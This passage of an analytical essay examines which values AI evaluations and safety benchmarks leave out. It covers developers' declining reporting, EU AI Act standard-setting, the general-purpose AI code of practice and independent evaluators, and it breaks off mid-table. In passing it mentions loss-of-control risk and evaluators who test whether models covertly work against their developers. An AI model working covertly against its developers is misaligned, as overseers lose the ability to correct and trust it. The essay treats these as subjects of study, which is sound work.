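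Those zeros are less alarming than they look, because the six benchmarks were mostly general ones such as MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and developers usually test for dangerous abilities separately. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, but left it out of the six. The results also depend on how the questions were sorted. BBQ supplied 30% of the questions, yet all the categories other than hallucination and unreliability, including bias, received only about 7% in total. If each question had one label, the model must have labelled many BBQ questions as something other than bias. That is defensible, since BBQ penalizes unsupported guesses, but a different labeller could have counted many more of the same questions as tests of bias.

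### What developers report, and why

The most detailed study of coverage is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel and colleagues, who used seven topics from an earlier academic taxonomy as their list. They examined 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. For each topic they gave a score from 0 to 3:

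- 0 if there was no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for X";
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method;
- 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result.

For environmental and financial costs, they also gave credit for details of hardware or resource use. Combining their quarterly averages for developers' release reports, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly figures:

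| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025 to September (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
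| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

By 2025, the average report scored below the level of a vague mention on every topic. Environmental costs, once the best-covered topic, had become one of the worst covered. New developers who never reported much may explain part of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta described its bias tests well for three earlier models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The score for bias reporting recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter, though that quarter had only 11 models.

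Third parties scored far higher than developers, averaging 2.64 against 0.77. The quarterly figures suggest an average of about 0.56 for developers' release reports. The comparison favours third parties because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies topic by topic. A paper on bias seems to have lost nothing by ignoring energy use, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped. Still, third parties covered bias, sensitive content and unequal performance much more thoroughly than developers did, though they had almost nothing on labour.

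To find out why developers report so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models. One said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing. A third said business customers focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputations, which would explain why sensitive content has ranked highest in recent years. Practical obstacles included staff shortages and computing providers that won't disclose where their data centres are.

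Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but people in the industry have little reason to invent unflattering ones. The decline in reporting is hard to blame on a lack of methods, given the earlier environmental reports. Politics in 2025 can't fully explain it either, because environmental reporting had already fallen by 2023 and reporting on bias had fallen by late 2024.

The scores measure what developers published, so a developer that scored zero may still have run a test. A 3 doesn't mean that the test was good, because a clear account of a bias test that covered only two genders could earn full marks.

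### The 2024 review and later surveys

To find out which tests existed, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 for an earlier Google DeepMind review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They sorted the evaluations by six areas of risk, by the type of output tested and by how much context each test took into account.

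Most evaluations covered only text. Four dealt with audio and none with video, although models that generated convincing speech and music already existed. Few covered malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or social, economic and environmental harm. Even the most popular area, representation and toxicity, was covered narrowly. Of its 95 evaluations, 23% looked for associations between two genders and various occupations. Most evaluations also examined only a model's output, without studying how people used the model or how it affected society.

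Rauh and colleagues convincingly explain some of this narrowness. The datasets Winogender and Winobias originally tested whether a program could match a pronoun to the right person. Researchers then reused them as general tests of bias, and people who built new tests for image models copied the pairing of gender with occupation. This process left out disability and religion, apparently without anyone deciding that they mattered less.

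Tests for harmful video existed, but they seemed to be missing partly because Rauh and colleagues counted only those that someone had applied to generative AI. They also searched only in English, and since their data end in 2023, the counts are now mainly of historical interest.

Surveys from 2026 suggest that some of the gaps remain. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they surveyed tested for known risks with prepared triggers, and only two looked for unforeseen risks. They also found that 143 used a single exchange with the model, which can't reveal harm that develops over weeks of conversation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) shows that a topic covered by several benchmarks can still have gaps. Nine of its 40 main benchmarks cover the safety of several agents working together, but all nine use artificial environments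 with restricted tools. None of the benchmarks tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long history to save space.

### Undone science

Sociologists studied missing research well before anyone counted missing AI tests. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title term for research that is unfunded, unfinished or ignored, but that social movements or other civil-society groups often think worth doing. Under this definition, somebody must have identified the research as missing. They describe four cases, and the gap became visible in a different way in each.

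In the Great Lakes region, a rival proposal exposed an omission in how chlorinated chemicals were regulated. Regulators assessed the chemicals one by one and restricted those proven harmful. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and an official US-Canadian commission argued that the whole class should count as dangerous unless industry could justify a particular use. They lost, but the dispute drew attention to how little work had gone into alternatives to chlorine. It also made clear that nobody could ever check the many thousands of chemicals individually, a task Frickel and colleagues call "undoable" science. Testing every AI model separately for every conceivable harm might be undoable too.

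Residents near oil refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana used cheap devices called buckets to capture a few minutes of air during flares and accidents. Official samples usually covered 24 hours, every sixth day, because the legal limits were averages. The residents had their samples analysed by a federally recognized method, which gave the results some credibility, and in 2002 Shell began monitoring the air in one Louisiana town, Norco. But officials could still object that a brief peak doesn't show the long-term average, and Shell's programme also measured averages. A benchmark's average score can similarly hide a very bad result for a small group.

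The third case, a British breast cancer charity, shows why a movement shouldn't be treated as having a single opinion. In more than 45 interviews, few supporters wanted any influence over research, and some thought it inappropriate to interfere with the scientists. Only a marginal part of the wider movement thought environmental causes of the disease were neglected. Someone who used the charity's priorities as a reference list would have missed this gap.

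Activists can also prevent research. One of 41 scientists interviewed at prestigious American universities said he avoided experiments on primates because of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but said many Americans considered the idea taboo. A search of rejected grant applications would probably have missed these decisions. The interviewers found them by asking scientists what they had chosen not to study.

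Frickel and colleagues present the four cases as exploratory, and three of them concern health and the environment. The cases therefore don't show how common such gaps are in AI, but they do suggest where to look. Patient associations made a similar difference for rare diseases, which *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* describes as long neglected by mainstream medical research.

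### Comparing suites

If one developer tests for a value and its rivals don't, the rivals probably could have. On Reuel and colleagues' scale, Meta averaged 2.75 for reporting environmental costs, Google 1.13, OpenAI 0.29 and Anthropic zero. Meta's score is evidence that a large company can report such costs. Similarly, China's required tests cover discrimination by occupation, which the bias benchmark BBQ omits.

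Such a comparison gives a false alarm when the value is present under another name. In Prandi and colleagues' table of benchmarks, only Microsoft uses the medical test MedQA, but the others may test medical knowledge differently. A value can also be missing because none of the people affected want it. American suites don't check for loyalty to "core socialist values", which is an exclusion only if some of the people affected would like them to. National averages need particular care because they can reflect a single company. Canada scored 1.00 overall in Reuel and colleagues' study and the United States 0.72, but all the Canadian models came from Cohere.

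The opposite mistake is to overlook a value because the suites appear to match. Two developers may both report a BBQ score even though one ran only the questions about age. *Evaluation Cards*, the separate project by Reuel and colleagues, records the subset and scoring rule behind each result, which makes such differences easier to spot. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago depended on one of the cities having acted, and if every suite omits a value, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

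### Tracing what people dropped or rejected

Old system cards, version histories, committee minutes and rejected submissions can reveal values that were once considered. HELM's fairness measures are an easy case, because the team explained why it dropped them. Meta's reporting on bias is harder, because outsiders can see only that Meta no longer reports the detail. Someone would have to ask Meta whether it had stopped running the tests or only stopped describing them.

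Dropping a test does not leave a value out if other tests in the suite still measure it. OpenAI still had other ways to test coding when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. A proposal may also have been rejected only because its questions were poor. A way to check is to see whether the same people accepted other tests with the same fault. A committee that kept RealToxicityPrompts despite its biases but rejected a caste test for comparable flaws would need to justify the difference. This method misses values that no one proposed testing, as with the scientists who censored themselves.

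### Working back from harm

Another way to find a missing value is to start with a harm discovered after release and ask whether any earlier test could have revealed it. There may have been no such test, or one may have existed that the developer didn't run, or the model may have been tested and passed.

Jiao and colleagues assembled 1,331 reported incidents involving children and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 779 to how people or institutions had deployed and supervised the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's own behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data. They conclude that tests of models are necessary but not enough to anticipate the most commonly reported harms. But the coders' agreement on causes was only moderate, and the researchers didn't check which tests each system had undergone.

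Two of their cases show why that check matters. In one, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. Each reply may have been within the rules, so a test that marks one reply at a time could have missed the danger, but a test of long conversations might have caught it. In the other, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Any detector makes some errors, and this error became serious because nobody confirmed the alarm before the police acted. A benchmark for the detector would not have covered the confirmation step, but a trial run at the school could have.

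The number of omissions an investigator finds depends on how strictly they match harms to tests. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors, and counted an incident as covered if the company had disclosed the same type of risk. It acknowledges that a closer comparison of the texts would have found fewer matches. Similarly, BBQ has questions about disability, but it would be generous to say that it covers a hiring program that rejects applicants who stammer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) audits test suites for AI agents using narrower categories, including how a failure occurred, its consequences and whether there was an attacker.

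A harm that no earlier test covered does not always show that a value was left out. The AI system may not have caused the harm, or nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. If the developer did run a suitable test, a single incident may be one of the rare failures that the test had already measured. A model that gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 relevant conversations will do so about ten times in a million. In that case, the developer did test for the value, and the dispute is about how many failures are acceptable.

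## Contesting exclusions through standards bodies and official codes

Standards committees help decide how many failures are acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to an "acceptable" level, but it gives no number. It also requires them to deal with bias in their data but doesn't specify a measure of fairness. Legislators left such details to technical standards, so people who want a value tested may have to persuade the committees that write those standards.

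### How a standard gets its legal effect

The European Commission asked two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. The Commission explained the legal effect of these standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

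A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance another way, which is riskier and probably more expensive. Companies also assess most high-risk systems themselves. If a standard calls for comparing error rates between men and women but not between native and non-native speakers, many companies will have no legal reason to run the language test.

A European standard normally goes through five steps:

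1. A national standards body, a committee or the Commission proposes a work item, which sets the subject and scope.
2. A working group of experts writes the draft and tries to reach consensus.
3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and decides whether to cite it.

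ISO and IEC, the equivalent international organizations, have their own AI committee, SC 42. Under their general rules, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, and several of those bodies must promise to provide experts. A proposal that interests only one country will therefore fail even if nobody objects.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity, so the convenor of a working group has to judge which objections are important and whether they have lasted long enough. The number of people on each side is a poor guide, because a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an anonymous expert describes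 people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and nobody outside the meetings can check the account, but a former consumer representative described similar behaviour on the record.

Deciding which work items to register is a form of gatekeeping. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reports that in September 2025 CEN and CENELEC's technical board stopped registering AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The board had an ordinary reason, since the requested standards were badly late, and the pause was to last until the responsible working group had dealt with the comments on them. But JTC 21 had approved a proposal for metrics on AI's environmental impact, which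 the Commission had left out of the high-risk requirements in its request, so the pause could have delayed that work.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. The first, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes, documents and checks its work. A company could follow it carefully without testing for caste bias.

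The more relevant draft is prEN 18283, on managing bias. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), it opened for public comment in October 2026 and will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair under the Act.

The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, respectively. The Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of supporting measures such as standards, but legislators chose fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties will therefore begin even if the bias standard is unfinished. The delay also gives outside groups 16 more months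 to influence the standard before the first of these duties apply.

CEN and CENELEC's attempt to catch up could reduce that advantage. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two exceptional measures. A small group of "already-active experts" would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that received a positive enquiry vote could skip the formal vote. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

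CEN and CENELEC kept the public enquiry, which is the main safeguard for people outside the committee. But under these rules, someone could point out a missing value, convince everybody, and still not see that value in the version companies use when the law takes effect. The experts who were already active also tend to have employers who can pay for their time.

### Who sits on the committee

No public list shows who works on JTC 21. The two available counts seem to contradict each other:

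| Count | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory (campaign group), January 2025 | Searched for people linked to JTC 21, mostly on LinkedIn, and found 143 | 55% from companies and consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| JTC 21's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025 | Asked experts about the interests they represent | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |

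The difference may come mostly from the categories. The campaign group's percentages leave 29 people unaccounted for. If all of them were independents or worked for public authorities, they, the academics and civil society would together make up 65 of 143 people, or 45%. If the 24 consultants had also called themselves independent, the share would be 62%. Consultants don't have to reveal their clients, so the headline result could depend on how they described themselves. Both samples may also be unrepresentative, since one relied on people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn and the other on people who answered a questionnaire about diversity. The Commission told the campaign group in January 2025 that industry was still the majority.

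The national committees matter more for the final votes. By the campaign group's count, industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. Seat counts are a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards.

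Outsiders can't easily find better evidence, because CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended or whom they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Ombudsman's decision of November 25, 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. She suggested ways for it to encourage more openness, but did not order the names to be published.

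### What outside groups can do, and what it costs

EU law gives four organizations a special role in standard-setting: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses. They can join any committee or working group, comment on drafts and publish a formal opinion during a ballot, but they can't vote. ETUC considers these opinions "nice to have" but of limited force, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers.

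Other groups can take part through their national bodies. The children's rights organization 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, have each found a way to take part. Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry. After the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it, so a group that lost in committee can still lobby politicians to object.

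Taking part in standards bodies takes money. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, but this has to cover standards on every subject, from face masks to wind turbines. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff working on standards and 14 to 17 experts who sit on committees. It would need 34 experts to have one in every national body that votes. ETUC calls the system "pay to play" because companies recover their costs by selling products that meet the standard, which unions can't do. Small companies have some of the same trouble. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organizations that develop AI, reports unequal influence in the committees.

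The Commission says EU funding covers most of the four organizations' costs. They hold some important positions. SBS runs the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. But ECOS, the one environmental organization with a guaranteed seat, seems only to monitor the AI work, according to the Commission. If nobody proposes a test of energy use for high-risk systems, the most likely reason may be that ECOS has other priorities.

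The definition of "risk" is the clearest case of a text being changed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, defines risk as risk to the organization. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies could have used that definition to weigh harm to people's rights against profit. Some participants wanted Europe to adopt the standard anyway, and the dispute delayed work on quality management for over a year. JTC 21 then reviewed the international text line by line and departed from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, because the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

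According to the same expert, nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42. Critics succeeded in Europe because the law used the word differently and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that ignored the legal meaning. A group asking for a value that the Act never mentions could not make that argument.

Evidence that consumer groups changed a clause is weaker. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning but identifies no requirement that would have been different without ANEC.

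### International standards and NIST's guidance

Much of what JTC 21 considers starts in SC 42. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, Luxembourg, 2026). They include a series on testing AI, with parts on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and on the quality of text generators. SC 42 also leads a joint project with JTC 21 on measuring the accuracy of language systems.

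Corporate Europe Observatory found that company employees were editing six of the seven international drafts for which it could identify an editor. The sample is small, but editors write the text that others have to argue against. The four organizations with guaranteed places in European standards work have no automatic right to join SC 42, so a consumer group that wants to influence a test method from the start may have to pay for two sets of meetings.

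In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance instead. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to define an evaluation's purpose and select benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. The advice on purpose and selection could greatly affect which values people test, since an evaluator who states her purpose may notice that her benchmarks don't serve it. But nobody has to follow the draft, and it is mainly for technical staff.

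NIST took comments on its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations until March 31, 2026. Civil rights and civil-society organizations responded with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praising the effort to make evaluations more valid and asking NIST to strengthen and expand it. NIST had invited comments on practices missing from the draft, so in principle the organizations could ask for almost anything. But NIST did not plan to publish the comments, which makes it hard for outsiders to see which requests it turned down.

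The guidance has already had some influence abroad. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred evaluators to AI 800-2 in its own advice, which leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. NIST has also published AI 800-3, which covers statistical methods and illustrates them with 22 models' results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Better statistics would show whether a two-point lead on those tests is real, but not whether the evaluator should have tested something else.

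### The code of practice, draft by draft

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The code's list of risks matters because developers have to evaluate their models for each one.

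The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, in December, divided risks into a main group and "additional risks for consideration", which included many risks to fundamental rights. Critics said this made it optional to address serious harms.

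The third draft, in March 2025, required developers to assess only four risks: cyber-attacks, the same group of weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moved large-scale discrimination to the optional group, which also included privacy and child sexual abuse material.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), traced the change to how the Code's drafters read the Act. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The drafters took this to mean that the risk must arise strictly from those capabilities. On this reading, discrimination doesn't qualify, because a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants too.

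The drafters' reading fits the definition's wording fairly well. CDT replied that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. The definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights. A recital can't override an article, but it can help to interpret one, so the drafters had a choice. A more capable model might also discriminate in ways that older ones could not, for instance by inferring someone's religion from a letter that doesn't seem to reveal it.

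The drafters faced pressure both to lengthen the list of systemic risks and to shorten it. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, protested against leaving rights and children's safety to "voluntary measures". WITNESS (2025), which works on video and human rights, and the CAIDP, a policy group that had taken part in the drafting, made similar complaints. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft had kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk.

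The groups did get a hearing. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), the consumer organization BEUC thanked the chairs for their openness and for a workshop with civil society. Access was still unequal, because the Commission offered dedicated workshops to model developers at a stage when the chairs only planned to invite civil-society groups to theirs (European Commission, 2025).

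The final code, published in July 2025, kept the four compulsory risks. It also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and "non-human welfare". Developers then decide which of these their model poses at a systemic level.

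The final wording is firmer than the voluntary appendix that the joint letter had attacked, but the groups did not get discrimination back on the compulsory list. A developer has to consider discrimination but may conclude that the risk isn't systemic, in which case the code gives it no reason to run a bias test. A critic can at least ask to see the reasoning. It is hard to say how much the protests influenced the wording, since the drafters had hundreds of comments from all sides.

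Rights groups have since gained another way to put their case. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of CDT's European office, as one of its two co-chairs. The forum can give advice but cannot put discrimination back on the list by itself.

### A precedent: the World Bank's index

Unions had similarly contested *Doing Business*, the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. One part, the Employing Workers Indicator, measured "flexibility in the regulation of employment", according to Devex's *World Bank to consider if taxes are good for business*. Tax Research UK's *World Bank changes its tune on tax and regulation* (2009) quotes a committee of the US House of Representatives as saying that the best scores went to countries with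 the least labour regulation in areas such as minimum wages. A government could therefore improve its score by weakening workers' protection, and the indicator would not measure what workers lost.

The Bank used the score as a guidepost in the assessments that help determine how much money the poorest countries receive. For a government that wanted to protect workers but feared losing funds, this use of the score comes close to power in Bachrach and Baratz's strict sense.

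Unions, members of the US Congress, the Bank's own evaluators and some of its executive directors attacked the indicator. In April 2009, the Bank announced that the indicator did not represent its policy and that staff should not base advice on it, as Aslam (2009) reported in *LABOUR*. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, mattered partly because critics could measure the indicator against its conventions. According to *U-turn on Doing Business* (2009) by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, the Bank promised to favour policies that followed those conventions, but the old method was still on its website in July.

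According to the ITUC, the international union confederation, the Bank removed the indicator from the index and the country rankings in the 2011 edition but kept the data in an annex.

The unions also wanted an indicator that rewarded protection. The Bank discussed one with the ILO, but the talks "apparently bogged down", according to ITUC's *World Bank ‘Doing Business’*, and some staff wanted the old indicator back. Removing a disputed measure proved easier than agreeing on its replacement. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data. Its successor, B-READY, scored 50 economies in its first edition and again includes labour. It also looks at the quality of labour regulation and public services, but the union report *From Doing Business to B-Ready* argues that the Bank is still pushing deregulation.

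The unions had worldwide organizations, treaties that most governments had accepted, and allies in a parliament that helped to fund the Bank. Critics of an AI benchmark may lack these advantages, and a campaign about how AI models treat people who stammer would probably have none of them.

### Whether committees should decide such questions

Some people who want AI rules to cover more values don't want technical committees to define those values. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, insists that standards must remain technical tools and not interfere with workers' rights or collective bargaining. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that private organizations should not make decisions about fundamental rights, although she has spent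 years representing workers in such organizations.

Their worry is reasonable, because engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is tolerable, and a union that helps write a standard on working conditions may make it look as if both sides had agreed. A standard may also give false comfort. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a former participant, warned that a company could complete every step for detecting bias and still sell a system that harms people.

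But a committee writing a standard on bias can't avoid the value question. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 from group A and 30 from group B are qualified. A system that selects exactly the qualified applicants selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. A system that selects 40% of each group would have to reject ten qualified people from A and accept ten unqualified people from B. The first system would fail a standard that requires equal selection rates, and the second would fail one that requires equal treatment of qualified applicants. If the committee lets companies choose the measure, each company decides what fairness means for its own product.

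Legislators could choose the measure and the limit themselves and leave the committee to set sample sizes and statistical methods. That would answer much of the objection, but they did not do so in the AI Act, and a single limit might not work well for both hiring and medicine. Until legislators make these choices, a group that stays away from the committee on principle leaves them to those who attend.

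Courts and equality bodies can also decide such questions after the fact. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's system for delivering job ads discriminated by gender, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Both acted after an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, as Napolitano recounts. A company that follows the future bias standard could still lose a similar case under discrimination law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements.

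## Contesting exclusions through outside evaluators

Global Witness investigated Facebook's job ads without a seat on a standards committee. Any group that can test an AI system can, in principle, publish results on a value that the developer ignored. But to change anything, it usually needs access to the system, money, legal protection, freedom to publish, and someone who has to respond. Global Witness had the last of these because equality bodies could rule on its findings.

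How much access an evaluator needs depends on the value being tested. Anyone with an account can ask a public chatbot about caste or farm animals and score the answers. Energy use, labellers' pay and safety practices are harder to check without the company's own records.

### Who tests, and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization behind it and that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside organizations. The same outside organizations appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of them, much as OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the money, and the funding is more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

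Any field with a few large donors would probably fail the standard of random allocation too. The study could trace only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts evaluations rather than values, so the 166 evaluations could cover many subjects or very few. But a group with an unfamiliar idea for a test probably has few places to apply for money.

A large funder can help get a test into government use. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, invited proposals for harder tests of what AI agents can do. Its main concern was AI that could threaten enormous numbers of lives. UK and US government institutes then used some of the resulting benchmarks, including tests of biology and cybersecurity, to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project on manipulation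 tests for the EU's AI Office. Manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks in the EU's code of practice, so an official list may guide donations as well as companies' own testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to fund and accredit evaluators, so that companies no longer select them. Evaluators would then find it easier to publish unwelcome results. The body would help with values that existing benchmarks omit only if it could also fund tests that no company or regulator had asked for.

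### More values, or deeper tests of a few risks

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyber-attacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm users or other people;
- weak information security, such as the theft of a model;
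- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

This list covers much more than catastrophes. Discrimination could count as unintended behaviour, but energy use, labellers' pay and animal welfare have no obvious place on it. Because one organization may lack some of the expertise an audit needs, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia of specialists. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have relevant experience but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

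Companies have recently invited in outside evaluators, mostly specialists in severe risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit, would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choices but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

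The law can also narrow what outside evaluators examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include publishing how it uses third parties to assess "catastrophic risks". Even an auditor who did this job perfectly would have no reason to ask about caste or dialect.

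Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* gives a commercial reason for the emphasis on dangerous abilities. A finding that a model could help with a cyber-attack also suggests that the model is impressive, so a developer can benefit from giving the evaluator access and featuring the result in a system card. The developer gets no such benefit from a finding that the model stereotypes disabled people. But there are also good reasons to test severe risks first. A pandemic would harm people whatever values they want AI tested for, and outsiders can't check some safeguards without confidential information.

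Uninvited evaluators have done more to widen the range of values tested. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties reported on bias far more thoroughly than developers did, and Transluce has evaluated how models behave in conversations about mental health. On this limited evidence, invited evaluators mainly deepen the testing of a few severe risks, while those working with public models are more likely to test for something new.

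In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen and O’Shaughnessy (2026) warn that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most. They cite a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Independence from developers doesn't guarantee a different outlook. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks in its data. An evaluator in one of them could have no ties to developers and still never consider caste. The study's simulation suggests that influence becomes less concentrated when more new benchmarks enter, which is a reason to fund newcomers.

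### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organizations. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs it, and dates the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, to December 2025. In September 2026, after several companies had called for "embedding" evaluators, meaning letting outsiders work inside the company, the Forum published an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions, each of which leaves something open for a missing value:

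| Condition | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
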